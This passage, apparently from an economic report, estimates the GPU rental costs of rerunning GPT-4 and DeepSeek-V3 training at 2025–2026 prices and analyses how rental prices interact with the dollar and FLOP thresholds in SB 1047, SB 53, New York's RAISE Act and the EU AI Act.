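The GPUs also have to be in a cluster built for training. They exchange results constantly during a run, so 8,192 chips spread over a dozen providers would be of little use. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the network between servers makes up about 19% of a cluster's hardware cost. In the NVIDIA design they used, clusters of 4,096 GPUs or more need an extra layer of switches. A cheap H100 listing may be for a single machine without this equipment.

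As with GPT-3, the lowest cost in the table's central column, $25 million, is only the run's share of a one-year contract. The whole contract for 8,192 H100s would have cost $122 million. A customer could instead have rented about 1,700 H100s for $25 million and trained for the whole year. Few developers would want to wait that long for a model, but it's the only way for a customer with only one run to do to get the contract price without paying for idle capacity.

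In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found H100s and B200s nearly impossible to rent on any terms, so even that option had mostly gone. The $35 million figure for that month is based on the rate paid by customers who managed to sign a contract, many of them presumably for far fewer chips.

Prices from very large deals may be a better guide, but they vary a lot. GPT-4's compute would cost $34 million on B200s at the $5.27 per GPU-hour that Tunguz inferred from SpaceX's filing, and $71 million at the roughly $11 that Google reportedly pays SpaceX. Both contracts cover far more compute than one such run needs. The 110,000 GPUs in Google's deal could in principle finish the run in about two and a half days.

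Leading developers usually get clusters of this size through long partnerships. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained a later model, GPT-4.5, for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft site in Arizona. An outsider with the same budget couldn't simply have rented that cluster at the posted hourly rate.

The chips are no longer rare. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that in December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size a month at 16-bit speeds, or one every 31 hours. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days for its run in 2022. Anyone else could rent such a site for a day and a half only if Microsoft agreed, and Microsoft has its own uses for it.

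## DeepSeek-V3: a run whose rental cost rose in 2026

DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA H800s, a variant of the H100. It assumed a rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. At H100 rents, the same hours would have cost $4.7 million on a one-year contract in October 2025 and $11.1 million at the median on-demand price in November 2026. More than half of that increase comes from switching from a contract price to an on-demand price. Within any one type of price, the cost rose by about a third.

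The original figure attracted attention because it was so low. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3 405B, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* attributes NVIDIA's record one-day loss of $600 billion in market value, in January 2025, to the news of DeepSeek's cheap training. Critics, who were mostly counting different things, soon replied that the real cost was hundreds of times higher.

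### The published GPU-hours

DeepSeek divided the total into three stages:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning to predict text) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer passages | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (fine-tuning the finished model) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours, so the cost calculation needs only a rental price. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. At 40% utilisation, that would take 2.31 million H100-hours, 13% fewer than the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported.

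DeepSeek's utilisation was about 35% of the H100's 16-bit peak. But it did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and its utilisation was 17% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives 23% because it assumes a slower plug-in version of the chip. The cost doesn't depend on which figure is right.

DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours itself, but they look credible. Epoch AI found no sign that the company had underreported its costs, and thought the hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours from a general formula, but this is a weaker check because the formula uses DeepSeek's own parameter count.

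Speed tests on the same model are more informative. DeepSeek's pre-training hours imply that each H800 processed about 1,540 tokens a second. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of test results for its training software, lists 1,297 tokens a second for each of 1,024 H100s in 2025. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a test that works out to about 1,410. DeepSeek's implied speed is 9–19% higher than these results, on a chip with slower connections. That is plausible for a team that wrote its own communication software, but someone using the public software would probably need 2.9 to 3.2 million GPU-hours for pre-training. At the median on-demand price in November 2026, the extra hours would add $1 million to $2 million.

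### The same hours at later prices

NVIDIA designed the H800 to comply with US export rules. It computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other GPUs more slowly. For one common kind of exchange between GPUs in the same machine, Epoch AI puts the H800 at around 100 gigabytes a second and the H100 at 225.

This matters for a mixture-of-experts model because each token has to travel to experts on other GPUs. Epoch AI calculates that just sending the tokens to their experts in the forward pass would have taken over 11 days if all the data had crossed the slower network between machines. The return trips and the backward pass could have pushed the total past the 55 days that pre-training took. DeepSeek avoided most of this delay by sending data while the chips were computing and by making it more likely that a token's experts were close together.

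With the same software, a rerun on H100s should therefore take no longer than the original and might be a little faster. SemiAnalysis tracks rents for nine kinds of GPU but not the H800, so the table uses H100 rents, grouped by type of price.

| Type of price | Date | Per GPU-hour | Cost of 2.788 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, midpoint | Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
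| One-year contract, midpoint | October 2025 | $1.70 | $4.7 million |
| One-year contract, midpoint | January 2026 | $1.78 | $5.0 million |
| One-year contract, midpoint | March 2026 | $2.35 | $6.6 million |
| One-year contract, midpoint | April 2026 | $2.40 | $6.7 million |
| Ornn index | Early August 2026 | $2.69 | $7.5 million |
| Ornn index | 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | $9.1 million |
| Completed neocloud rentals | 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | $7.6 million |
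| On-demand, median | November 2025 | $2.99 | $8.3 million |
| On-demand, median | November 2026 | $3.98 | $11.1 million |

DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour was a fair price for a one-year H100 contract at the time. At later contract prices, the run's $5.576 million cost would have been 15% lower in October 2025 and 20% higher in April 2026. Comparing the original contract-based figure with the $11.1 million on-demand cost would make the price of the run appear to have doubled.

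The November 2025 on-demand price in the table is calculated from the 33% rise over the following year. Based on that price, moving from a contract to on-demand rental in autumn 2025 would have added roughly $3.6 million of the $6.4 million difference between the lowest and highest costs, and the later rise in market prices added the other $2.8 million. SemiAnalysis' range for on-demand prices in December 2025 was $2.20–3.00, so the typical price may have been below $2.99, in which case the rise in market prices accounts for more of the difference.

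The rise is better established than the split. Contract prices rose 35% between January and April 2026, Ornn's H100 index rose 35% between January and late October, and the on-demand median rose 33% in the year to November. These series cover different periods and probably different providers, but three similar increases would be unlikely if rents had been flat. The drop from $9.1 million in September to $7.6 million in October is less meaningful because it compares two different indices. Using EconoTimes' median of advertised rates for the same October week, the cost would be $9.8 million.

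On-demand prices are the better guide to the cost of a one-off run, as with GPT-3. At DeepSeek's speed, the run would take 57 days on 2,048 GPUs, and SemiAnalysis groups rentals of under three months with on-demand and spot rentals. Finding 2,048 GPUs might have been harder than paying for them. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left.

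### Whether B200s would have avoided the rise

The B200's peak 16-bit speed is 2.3 times the H100's, but the gain on this model seems smaller. NVIDIA measured 2,790 tokens a second per B200, which is 1.8 times DeepSeek's speed on H800s and about twice the speed in the better H100 test. If the other two stages sped up by the same factor, the whole run would take 1.54 million B200-hours.

On 7 September 2026, those B200 hours would have cost $10.4 million at Ornn's index price, compared with $9.1 million for H100s at DeepSeek's speed. At Nebius's October rates, the B200s would have cost $13.1 million and the H100s $12.5 million. With public software on both chips, the B200 would have cost 4% more in September and 4% less in October, so the choice of chip made little difference to the price.

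Costs would also have risen for customers who had already planned to use B200s. Silicon Data's prices imply a rise from about $7.7 million in January to between $8.5 million and $8.9 million in August. Ornn's index implies a much steeper rise, from $3.6 million in early March, though few people could have rented a cluster at that price.

A GB200 system, which uses chips of the same generation, does much better. It has fast connections among 72 GPUs, whereas a standard B200 machine has them among eight, so tokens can reach most of their experts without crossing the slower network. With the same version of the software, NVIDIA measured 4,021 tokens a second per GB200. A later edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* gives 4,912, which would cut the run to about 876,000 GPU-hours. At that speed, the run would be cheaper on GB200s than on H100s at $3.98 an hour if GB200s rented for less than about $12.70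 an hour.

An owner might have saved more than a renter. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, estimate that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 2.8 times the speed on DeepSeek-V3, so the cost per token would be about 44% lower. But in August 2025, Patel and Nishball knew of no large training run completed on GB200s. The connections inside the racks kept failing and the diagnostic tools were poor, so downtime would have used up some of the saving.

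All these speeds are also somewhat optimistic. Like the speed tests at GPT-3's size, NVIDIA's leave out breakdowns, and they spread the tokens evenly among the experts, which doesn't quite happen in real training. Speed also depends heavily on software. NVIDIA says that software changes alone made DeepSeek-V3 train about six times as fast in one popular toolkit and nearly ten times as fast in another on the GB300, another Blackwell system. The later edition of the test results has no B200 entry for this model. If the B200 gained as much from newer software as the GB200 did, its September cost would have been $8.5 million, 7% below the H100's.

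### The dispute over the $5.6 million

DeepSeek said in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Much of the public discussion ignored this. Interconnects had called it deceptive to judge a model's cost by its final run alone, but added a note acknowledging that DeepSeek had been explicit about the limits of its figure.

In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) don't dispute the GPU-hours, but they call the $6 million headline wrong because it leaves out research, staff and the cost of owning the hardware. They compare it to giving the price of one component as the price of the whole product. They also argue that Anthropic, which trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for tens of millions of dollars, would not have needed to raise billions if the final run were the whole cost of a model.

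The figures in this argument cover very different things:

| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | Renting GPUs for V3's final run | DeepSeek |
| About $1 million | GPU time to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1 | Epoch AI |
| About $500 million | One year of running the company | Interconnects |
| Over $500 million | GPU purchases over the company's history | Patel and colleagues |
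| About $1.6 billion | All its servers | Patel and colleagues |
| $944 million | Operating those servers | Patel and colleagues |

Press coverage often treated the company's total spending on servers as a correction of the $5.576 million figure. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* compares $1.6 billion of hardware with the $6 million run, and TechSpot describes the $1.6 billion as the company's true costs. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* gives $1.3 billion, also citing SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot also attribute the $6 million to R1, although DeepSeek published that figure for V3.

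A company's servers are a poor measure of what one model cost. Patel and colleagues believe that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 GPUs of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. The two used them for trading, research and serving models as well as training. That many GPUs provide 438 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's final run used 0.6% of those hours. The cluster that trained V3 is a fairer hardware comparison. Its 2,048 chips would cost $61 million at $30,000 each, which Interconnects gives as the market price of an H100. That excludes servers and networking, and the owner could use the chips for years afterwards.

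Estimates of DeepSeek's spending are also much less certain than the GPU-hours. Interconnects cites outside estimates that its fleet is equivalent to between 20,000 and 50,000 A100s, and says it isn't known whether the company owns or rents them. Patel and colleagues think it mostly runs its own data centres.

### The cost of being first and the cost of repeating

Interconnects suggests that the pre-training experiments for V3 probably used two to four times as much compute as the published run. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would add $11 million to $22 million, for a total of $17 million to $28 million. This estimate is a guess based on laboratories' common practice of testing ideas in thousands of small runs before training a large model. The total overlaps with the upper part of Cottier and colleagues' range for whole projects, which is 1.2 to 4 times the final run.

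Staff costs are additional. V3's report lists 139 technical authors, and salaries could easily exceed $10 million a year, according to Interconnects. Some of the work behind V3 also went into earlier models. Multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate text, took a team several months to develop, according to Patel and colleagues, and DeepSeek had already used it in V2. Calculating a total would mean deciding how much of the earlier research to charge to V3, and DeepSeek hasn't published enough information to do that.

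So the final-run cost is only a minimum for the first developer of such a model, and probably a small part of what that developer spends. It is a much better guide for someone repeating the run, because DeepSeek has already found which ideas work and described many of them in detail. But the company released the model without its training data or the full training code. Interconnects argues that the published cost could be taken at face value only if DeepSeek had released both. Without them, a team would have to collect its own 14.8 trillion tokens, rebuild much of the software and run experiments to check that everything worked.

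A team that only wanted a model as good as V3 could use newer methods instead. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. Two years at that rate would reduce V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours to about 174,000, which would cost around $700,000 at the November 2026 on-demand median. The rate is a rough average, and nobody has measured it for V3. Even much slower progress could easily have outweighed a one-third rise in rents, so a model as good as V3 probably became cheaper to train in 2026, although repeating V3's own run became more expensive.

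## Laws that set thresholds in dollars or in operations

Some AI laws cover only models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. Lawmakers in California and New York also tried adding a minimum cost in dollars, which makes the set of models a law covers depend on GPU rental prices. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices.

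At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP cost $119 million on one-year H100 contracts in October 2025, when those contracts were cheapest, so a run just over that size would still have met both the compute and cost tests. On Ornn's B200 index, the same run would have failed the cost test in early March 2026, at $71 million, and met it again by late April, at $153 million. Both states have since replaced the cost test with a test of the developer's revenue. The EU uses a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and has no minimum cost.

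### How SB 1047 defined a covered model

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. The final text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), gives two ways for a model to be covered before 2027:

- A developer trains it with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, at a cost of more than $100 million.
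- A developer makes it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

Developers would have assessed the cost themselves, using the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". A later change in rental prices would therefore not have changed whether a model was covered. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the thresholds in operations, but not the dollar amounts.

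An inflation clause would have raised the dollar amounts every year from 2026, in line with California's consumer price index. At 3% a year, for example, $100 million would become $134 million after ten years. But GPU rents don't follow consumer prices, so the amount of compute that the adjusted sum could buy would still have changed a lot.

The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning would hardly have mattered. At 40% utilisation, 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes 21 million H100-hours. Those hours would cost less than $10 million only if an H100 rented for under $0.47 an hour, and at the October 2025 contract price they would have cost $36 million.

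Legislators were more worried about fine-tuning. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June hearing, cites OpenAI's claim that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for 13 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on 200,000 tokens would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or a quarter of an hour on one H100, and cost less than a dollar. Under the bill, the original developer would have remained responsible for its model until someone else's fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of so many possible versions.

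Rental prices could also have affected the fines under California's SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), which covers the state's next bill, says that SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the fine for a first offence could have reached $12 million at the October 2025 contract price and $17 million at the March 2026 price.

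### When 10^26 FLOP costs less than $100 million

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million if every 10^18 FLOP costs $1. An H100 at 40% utilisation does 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the run would cost less than $100 million if the chip rents for less than $1.42 an hour. The break-even rent for a B200 is $3.24 an hour. The run would take 70 million H100-hours or 31 million B200-hours.

| Utilisation | Break-even rent, H100 | Break-even rent, B200 |
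|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1.07 | $2.43 |
| 40% | $1.42 | $3.24 |
| 50% | $1.78 | $4.05 |
| 60% | $2.14 | $4.86 |

At rents above these, the dollar test made no difference to a run of more than 10^26 FLOP. At lower rents, a developer could use somewhat more than 10^26 FLOP without being covered. The dollar test could only narrow the bill's scope, because a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP stayed out however high rents went.

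In June 2024, rents could still fall somewhat before the run would cost less than $100 million. It would have cost $197 million at the contract price of early 2024 and $140 million at the fourth-quarter price. The committee pointed out that the cost might one day drop below $100 million. If models of that size had proved dangerous by then, it said, the legislature might have to change the dollar amount itself.

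The H100's rental price came close to the break-even rent in October 2025. The lower quartile of one-year contract prices was $1.45 an hour, so at least three-quarters of customers were paying more than the break-even rent. But the break-even rent rises with utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the run would have cost $95 million at the midpoint price of $1.70, and the bill would not have covered it. If two developers had used the same number of FLOP on the same chips, the bill could have covered only the less efficient one.

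In early March 2026, Ornn's index put the B200's rent at $2.31, below its break-even level of $3.24. At that rent, $100 million would have bought 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the index then rose steadily to its late April level of $4.95, it passed $3.24 in late March. A developer could have claimed to be exempt if it started a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in early March, but not if it started the same run in late April.

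### Whether a spot index is an "average market price"

A claim of exemption in March would have relied on a spot index for one kind of chip, which seems a weak basis when contracts make up most of the rental market. At that month's contract price for H100s, the run would have cost $165 million.

Other B200 prices also give a different result. At Silicon Data's January price, the run would have cost about $154 million. In late April, according to Tunguz, some providers asked little more for a B200 than for an H200, while others charged far more because the chips were scarce. An average price therefore depends heavily on which providers it includes and how it weights them.

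SB 1047 also didn't specify which chip's prices to use, though a developer would presumably have used prices for the chips it trained on. According to Tunguz, a B200 cost $1.80 an hour more than an H200 in late April 2026, which puts the H200 at $3.15. The H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the run would have cost $221 million on H200s and $153 million on B200s.

The index does have the advantage of recording what customers paid. The bill valued compute at market prices whether or not the developer could have rented it at those prices, so it wouldn't have mattered that hardly anyone in March could rent the roughly 14,300 B200s that a run of this size would need for 90 days. The developer also only had to assess the cost "reasonably", so it might have been able to defend a favourable index.

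The contract price looks like the better measure for a cluster this large. At that price and 40% utilisation, a run of just over 10^26 FLOP was always within the bill's scope.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which had a similar pair of tests, in 2025. According to Alston & Bird, the original act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It defined a large developer as one that had trained such a model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

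The act also covered some much cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its outputs to give it similar abilities. JD Supra gives the minimum compute cost for these as $5 million. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) instead puts the $5 million in the definition of a large developer. The difference is probably small in practice, because an ordinary frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million, so a $5 million minimum could matter only for distilled ones.

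Renting DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours would have cost $4.7 million at the October 2025 contract price and $6.6 million at the March 2026 one. If a developer had used the same number of GPU-hours to distill a frontier model, the resulting model would have been below the $5 million line in October and above it in March. The developer would still have been exempt unless it had also spent over $100 million in total.

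These tests never applied to anyone. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amendment removed the minimum cost and the rule on distilled models. It kept the 10^26 threshold and defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

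The original test had the advantage of covering developers with little revenue. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that the legislature looked at spending on compute because most AI developers were still in that position. A start-up that raised $1 billion and spent $300 million of it on training would have counted as a large developer under the original act, but under the amended act it doesn't count as one until its revenue passes $500 million.

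### California's SB 53

California lawmakers considered nearly every combination of dollar and FLOP thresholds before passing a law. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in early 2025, at first mainly to protect whistleblowers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a March version that had no FLOP threshold and covered anyone who had trained a model with compute costing at least $100 million.

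If the law had used only a dollar test, higher rents would have brought smaller models into scope. At H100 contract prices, $100 million bought 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2025 but 6.1 × 10^25 in March 2026. A run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost less than $100 million at the October price and more at the March price, so whether the law applied would have depended on when the run started.

By July, Wiener had expanded the bill and replaced the dollar test with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted that the bill, unlike SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, had no dollar test. To avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, the Assembly committee then added a minimum annual revenue of $100 million, an amount Anthropic had recently mentioned in its own proposal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later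 analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reports that the minimum had risen to $500 million by September in response to opponents.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must report serious safety incidents and publish basic information about its new models. Developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments.

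SB 53 counts the compute used in a model's initial training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) that the developer applies. A model that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in its initial run and 3 × 10^25 in later training is therefore above the threshold. The cost of the initial run alone can understate the cost of reaching the threshold.

### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

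The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Act sets no cost threshold, but regulators may consider the estimated cost of training when deciding whether to designate other models, along with factors such as the number of parameters, test results and the number of users.

The threshold is a tenth of California's, so reaching it costs a tenth as much. The table gives both costs, and its last column shows how much compute would have met a threshold set only in dollars.

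| Date | Chip | Type of price | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | FLOP for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | H100 | One-year contract | $21 million | $214 million | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | H100 | One-year contract | $14 million | $140 million | 7.1 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | H100 | One-year contract | $12 million | $119 million | 8.4 × 10^25 |
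| March 2026 | H100 | One-year contract | $17 million | $165 million | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $7 million | $71 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Late April 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $15 million | $153 million | 6.5 × 10^25 |
| 7 September 2026 | B200 | Ornn index | $21 million | $208 million | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| November 2026 | H100 | On-demand, median | $28 million | $279 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |

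At every price in the table, a developer could reach the EU's threshold for less than $30 million. GPT-4's training compute, an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used about a third of the threshold amount. Because the EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, a developer may reach the threshold with a final run that costs less than the table's figures.

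### Which developers each test catches

The main argument for a dollar test is that it keeps exempting small developers as compute gets cheaper. Suppose the cost of 10^26 FLOP fell from $200 million to $20 million. A law with only a FLOP threshold would then cover a company with $20 million to spend on training. Adding SB 1047's $100 million minimum would exempt that company and every other developer that used less than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign page for the bill, stressed that the bill would affect only an extremely small set of developers. The Assembly committee rejected the claim that SB 1047 would impose exorbitant costs on start-ups.

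The argument against a dollar threshold is that it would let larger training runs escape the rules as chips got cheaper, even though cheaper chips don't make a model safer. If 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model, it is still enough when it costs $20 million, and more people can then afford it. Better training methods make this worse, since the same compute produces a more capable model.

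A fixed FLOP threshold can also become outdated. In its 2024 analysis, the committee suggested that models trained with 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be harmless, and that testing them rigorously might make no sense once models with 10 to 1,000 times as much compute existed. In that case, a FLOP threshold would burden small developers for little benefit. The concern was less pressing in 2026, when higher rental prices made both thresholds more expensive to reach.

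A FLOP threshold is easier to plan around than a dollar threshold. A developer can estimate its operations from the size of the model and the data before training starts, but to estimate the cost it also has to choose a chip, a utilisation rate and a price series. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto concluded that training compute may still be the most attractive measure of this kind. The group considered monetary cost difficult to compare between developers, and recommended that compute, if used at all, be a first filter to find developers that might need closer scrutiny.

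Outsiders can't easily check how many operations a training run used or how much it cost. OpenAI never published GPT-4's compute, and outsiders would need that figure to estimate the cost. Revenue is probably easier for a regulator to verify, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies to thresholds in either dollars or operations. In his veto message, he argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need another law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature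 can make them.

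## The four runs compared with chip prices and computing per dollar

At equal utilisation, a dollar of GPU rent bought about seven times as many FLOP in October 2025 as in mid-2020, an average gain of 44% a year. By September 2026, it bought only 3.6 times as many as in mid-2020, an average gain of 23% a year over that longer period. People who bought chips saw steadier gains, because purchase prices moved much less than rents.

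### The four runs in one table

The table gives each run's cost at an early price, at the October 2025 contract price for H100s ($1.70 an hour) and at Ornn's H100 index for 7 September 2026 ($3.28). Both yearly changes are measured from the early price. Costs in the first three rows are based on 40% utilisation at every date, and those in the last row are based on DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours.

| Run | Early price | Cost then | October 2025 | Change per year | September 2026 | Change per year |
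|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019, TPU v3, list price | $43,000 | $3,880 | −30% | $7,490 | −21% |
| GPT-3 | Mid-2020, V100, Lambda's rate | $2.62 million | $375,000 | −31% | $723,000 | −19% |
| GPT-4 | First half of 2023, H100, one-year contract | $45 million | $25 million | −21% | $48 million | +2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fourth quarter of 2024, H100, one-year contract | $5.6 million | $4.7 million | −16% | $9.1 million | +31% |

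The yearly changes differ because the starting prices differ. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 rows start with older chips, so their changes include the saving from switching to the H100. The other two rows start with the H100, so they show only the change in its rent. All four costs rose by the same 93% between October 2025 and September 2026 because each rerun takes a fixed number of H100-hours.

Part of the 93% rise comes from switching from a contract price to a spot index. On contract prices alone, the rise was 41% by April 2026. By that measure, DeepSeek-V3's run cost 20% more than at the end of 2024, an increase of 14% a year instead of 31%.

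The close match between GPT-2 and GPT-3 is partly luck. The $43,000 figure for GPT-2 uses Google's full list price, while Lambda's $1.50 was probably a three-year reserved rate. With Google's 55% discount for a three-year commitment, GPT-2's cost would have fallen by 21% a year to October 2025 instead of 30%.

The dollar amounts are much more certain for some runs than for others. OpenAI published GPT-3's compute and DeepSeek published its GPU-hours, but GPT-4's compute could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP even if the leaked details of its cluster are right. For these three runs, an error in the compute changes every cost in the row by the same factor, so the relative changes from year to year stay the same.

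GPT-2 is different because its starting cost is based on the number of chips OpenAI rented, regardless of how much computing they did. If the chips ran at 10% of their peak instead of 40%, the run used a quarter as much compute, and its cost fell by 43% a year to October 2025.

### The trend depends on the end date

The next table compares Lambda's mid-2020 V100 rate, which works out to $8,330 per 10^21 FLOP, with several later prices. A 44% yearly rise in FLOP per dollar is the same as a 31% yearly fall in cost per FLOP.

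| End date | Chip and type of price | Per GPU-hour | Per 10^21 FLOP | Fall since 2020 | Growth in FLOP per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 | $1,190 | 7.0-fold | 44% |
| Early March 2026 | B200, Ornn index | $2.31 | $713 | 11.7-fold | 53% |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 | $1,650 | 5.1-fold | 33% |
| 7 September 2026 | H100, Ornn index | $3.28 | $2,300 | 3.6-fold | 23% |
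| 7 September 2026 | B200, Ornn index | $6.75 | $2,080 | 4.0-fold | 25% |
| November 2026 | H100, on-demand median | $3.98 | $2,790 | 3.0-fold | 19% |
| 28 November 2026 | B200, implied price | $9.52 | $2,940 | 2.8-fold | 17% |

The last price comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which doesn't name the index it uses.

Measured from the same starting price, the doubling time for computing per dollar was 1.6 years as of early March 2026 and 4.3 years as of the end of November. Neither figure is a good basis for a forecast, because the first measurement ends during a brief dip in one index and the second during a shortage.

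Different types of rental price can even move in opposite directions. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, Ornn's H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from about $1.78 to $2.35.

A later starting date removes most of the gain from newer chips. FLOP per dollar on one-year H100 contracts grew 26% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, but only 9% a year from early 2023 to March 2026.

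All these rates assume that utilisation stayed the same. If it rose from the 20% that OpenAI measured on its V100s to 40%, the fall in cost since 2020 would double, to 14-fold by October 2025 and 7-fold by September 2026. Yearly growth would then be 64% to the first date and 37% to the second. Higher utilisation would account for a factor of 2 in the 7-fold fall, and newer chips and changes in rent would account for the remaining factor of 3.6.

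### AWS cut its list prices, then raised some of them

The largest clouds rarely change their posted prices, and AWS has raised some and cut others. AWS's *Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances* (2025) lists cuts in on-demand prices from 1 June 2025 of 44% for the H100, 33% for the A100 and 25% for the H200. Customers who committed to one or three years of use got similar cuts on most plans.

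AWS also sells Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPUs for a fixed period, from a day to several weeks. They suit a single training run better than a year's contract does. The customer pays in advance, and AWS resets the price every few months according to supply and demand. It lowered these prices once in 2024 and twice in 2025, then raised them by about 15% in January 2026, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. For one H200 machine, the rate per GPU-hour rose from $4.33 to $4.98.

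AWS raised prices a second time on 1 July, by about 20%, according to TradingPedia's *AWS Raises GPU Capacity Block Prices 20% for AI Workloads* (2026). The same H200 then cost $5.97, 38% more than at the end of 2025. An H100 cost $5.19 in the United States and $4.72 elsewhere. An example in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists an H100 in Ohio at $3.93 in March 2025, so the US rate rose 32% in about 15 months.

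Westenberg's October figure for an H100 block, also $5.97, may be wrong. AWS was already charging that price for an H200, so the figure may come from confusing the two chips. But it could also be correct, because a further 15% rise from $5.19 would give the same number, and AWS had scheduled a price update for October.

AWS told ITPro in January that it remained committed to not raising on-demand prices, and it did not raise them in July either. A price series based on AWS's on-demand rates would therefore show a large fall in 2025 and no rise by July 2026. Customers could not necessarily get those prices, because on-demand GPUs were sold out across the market in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

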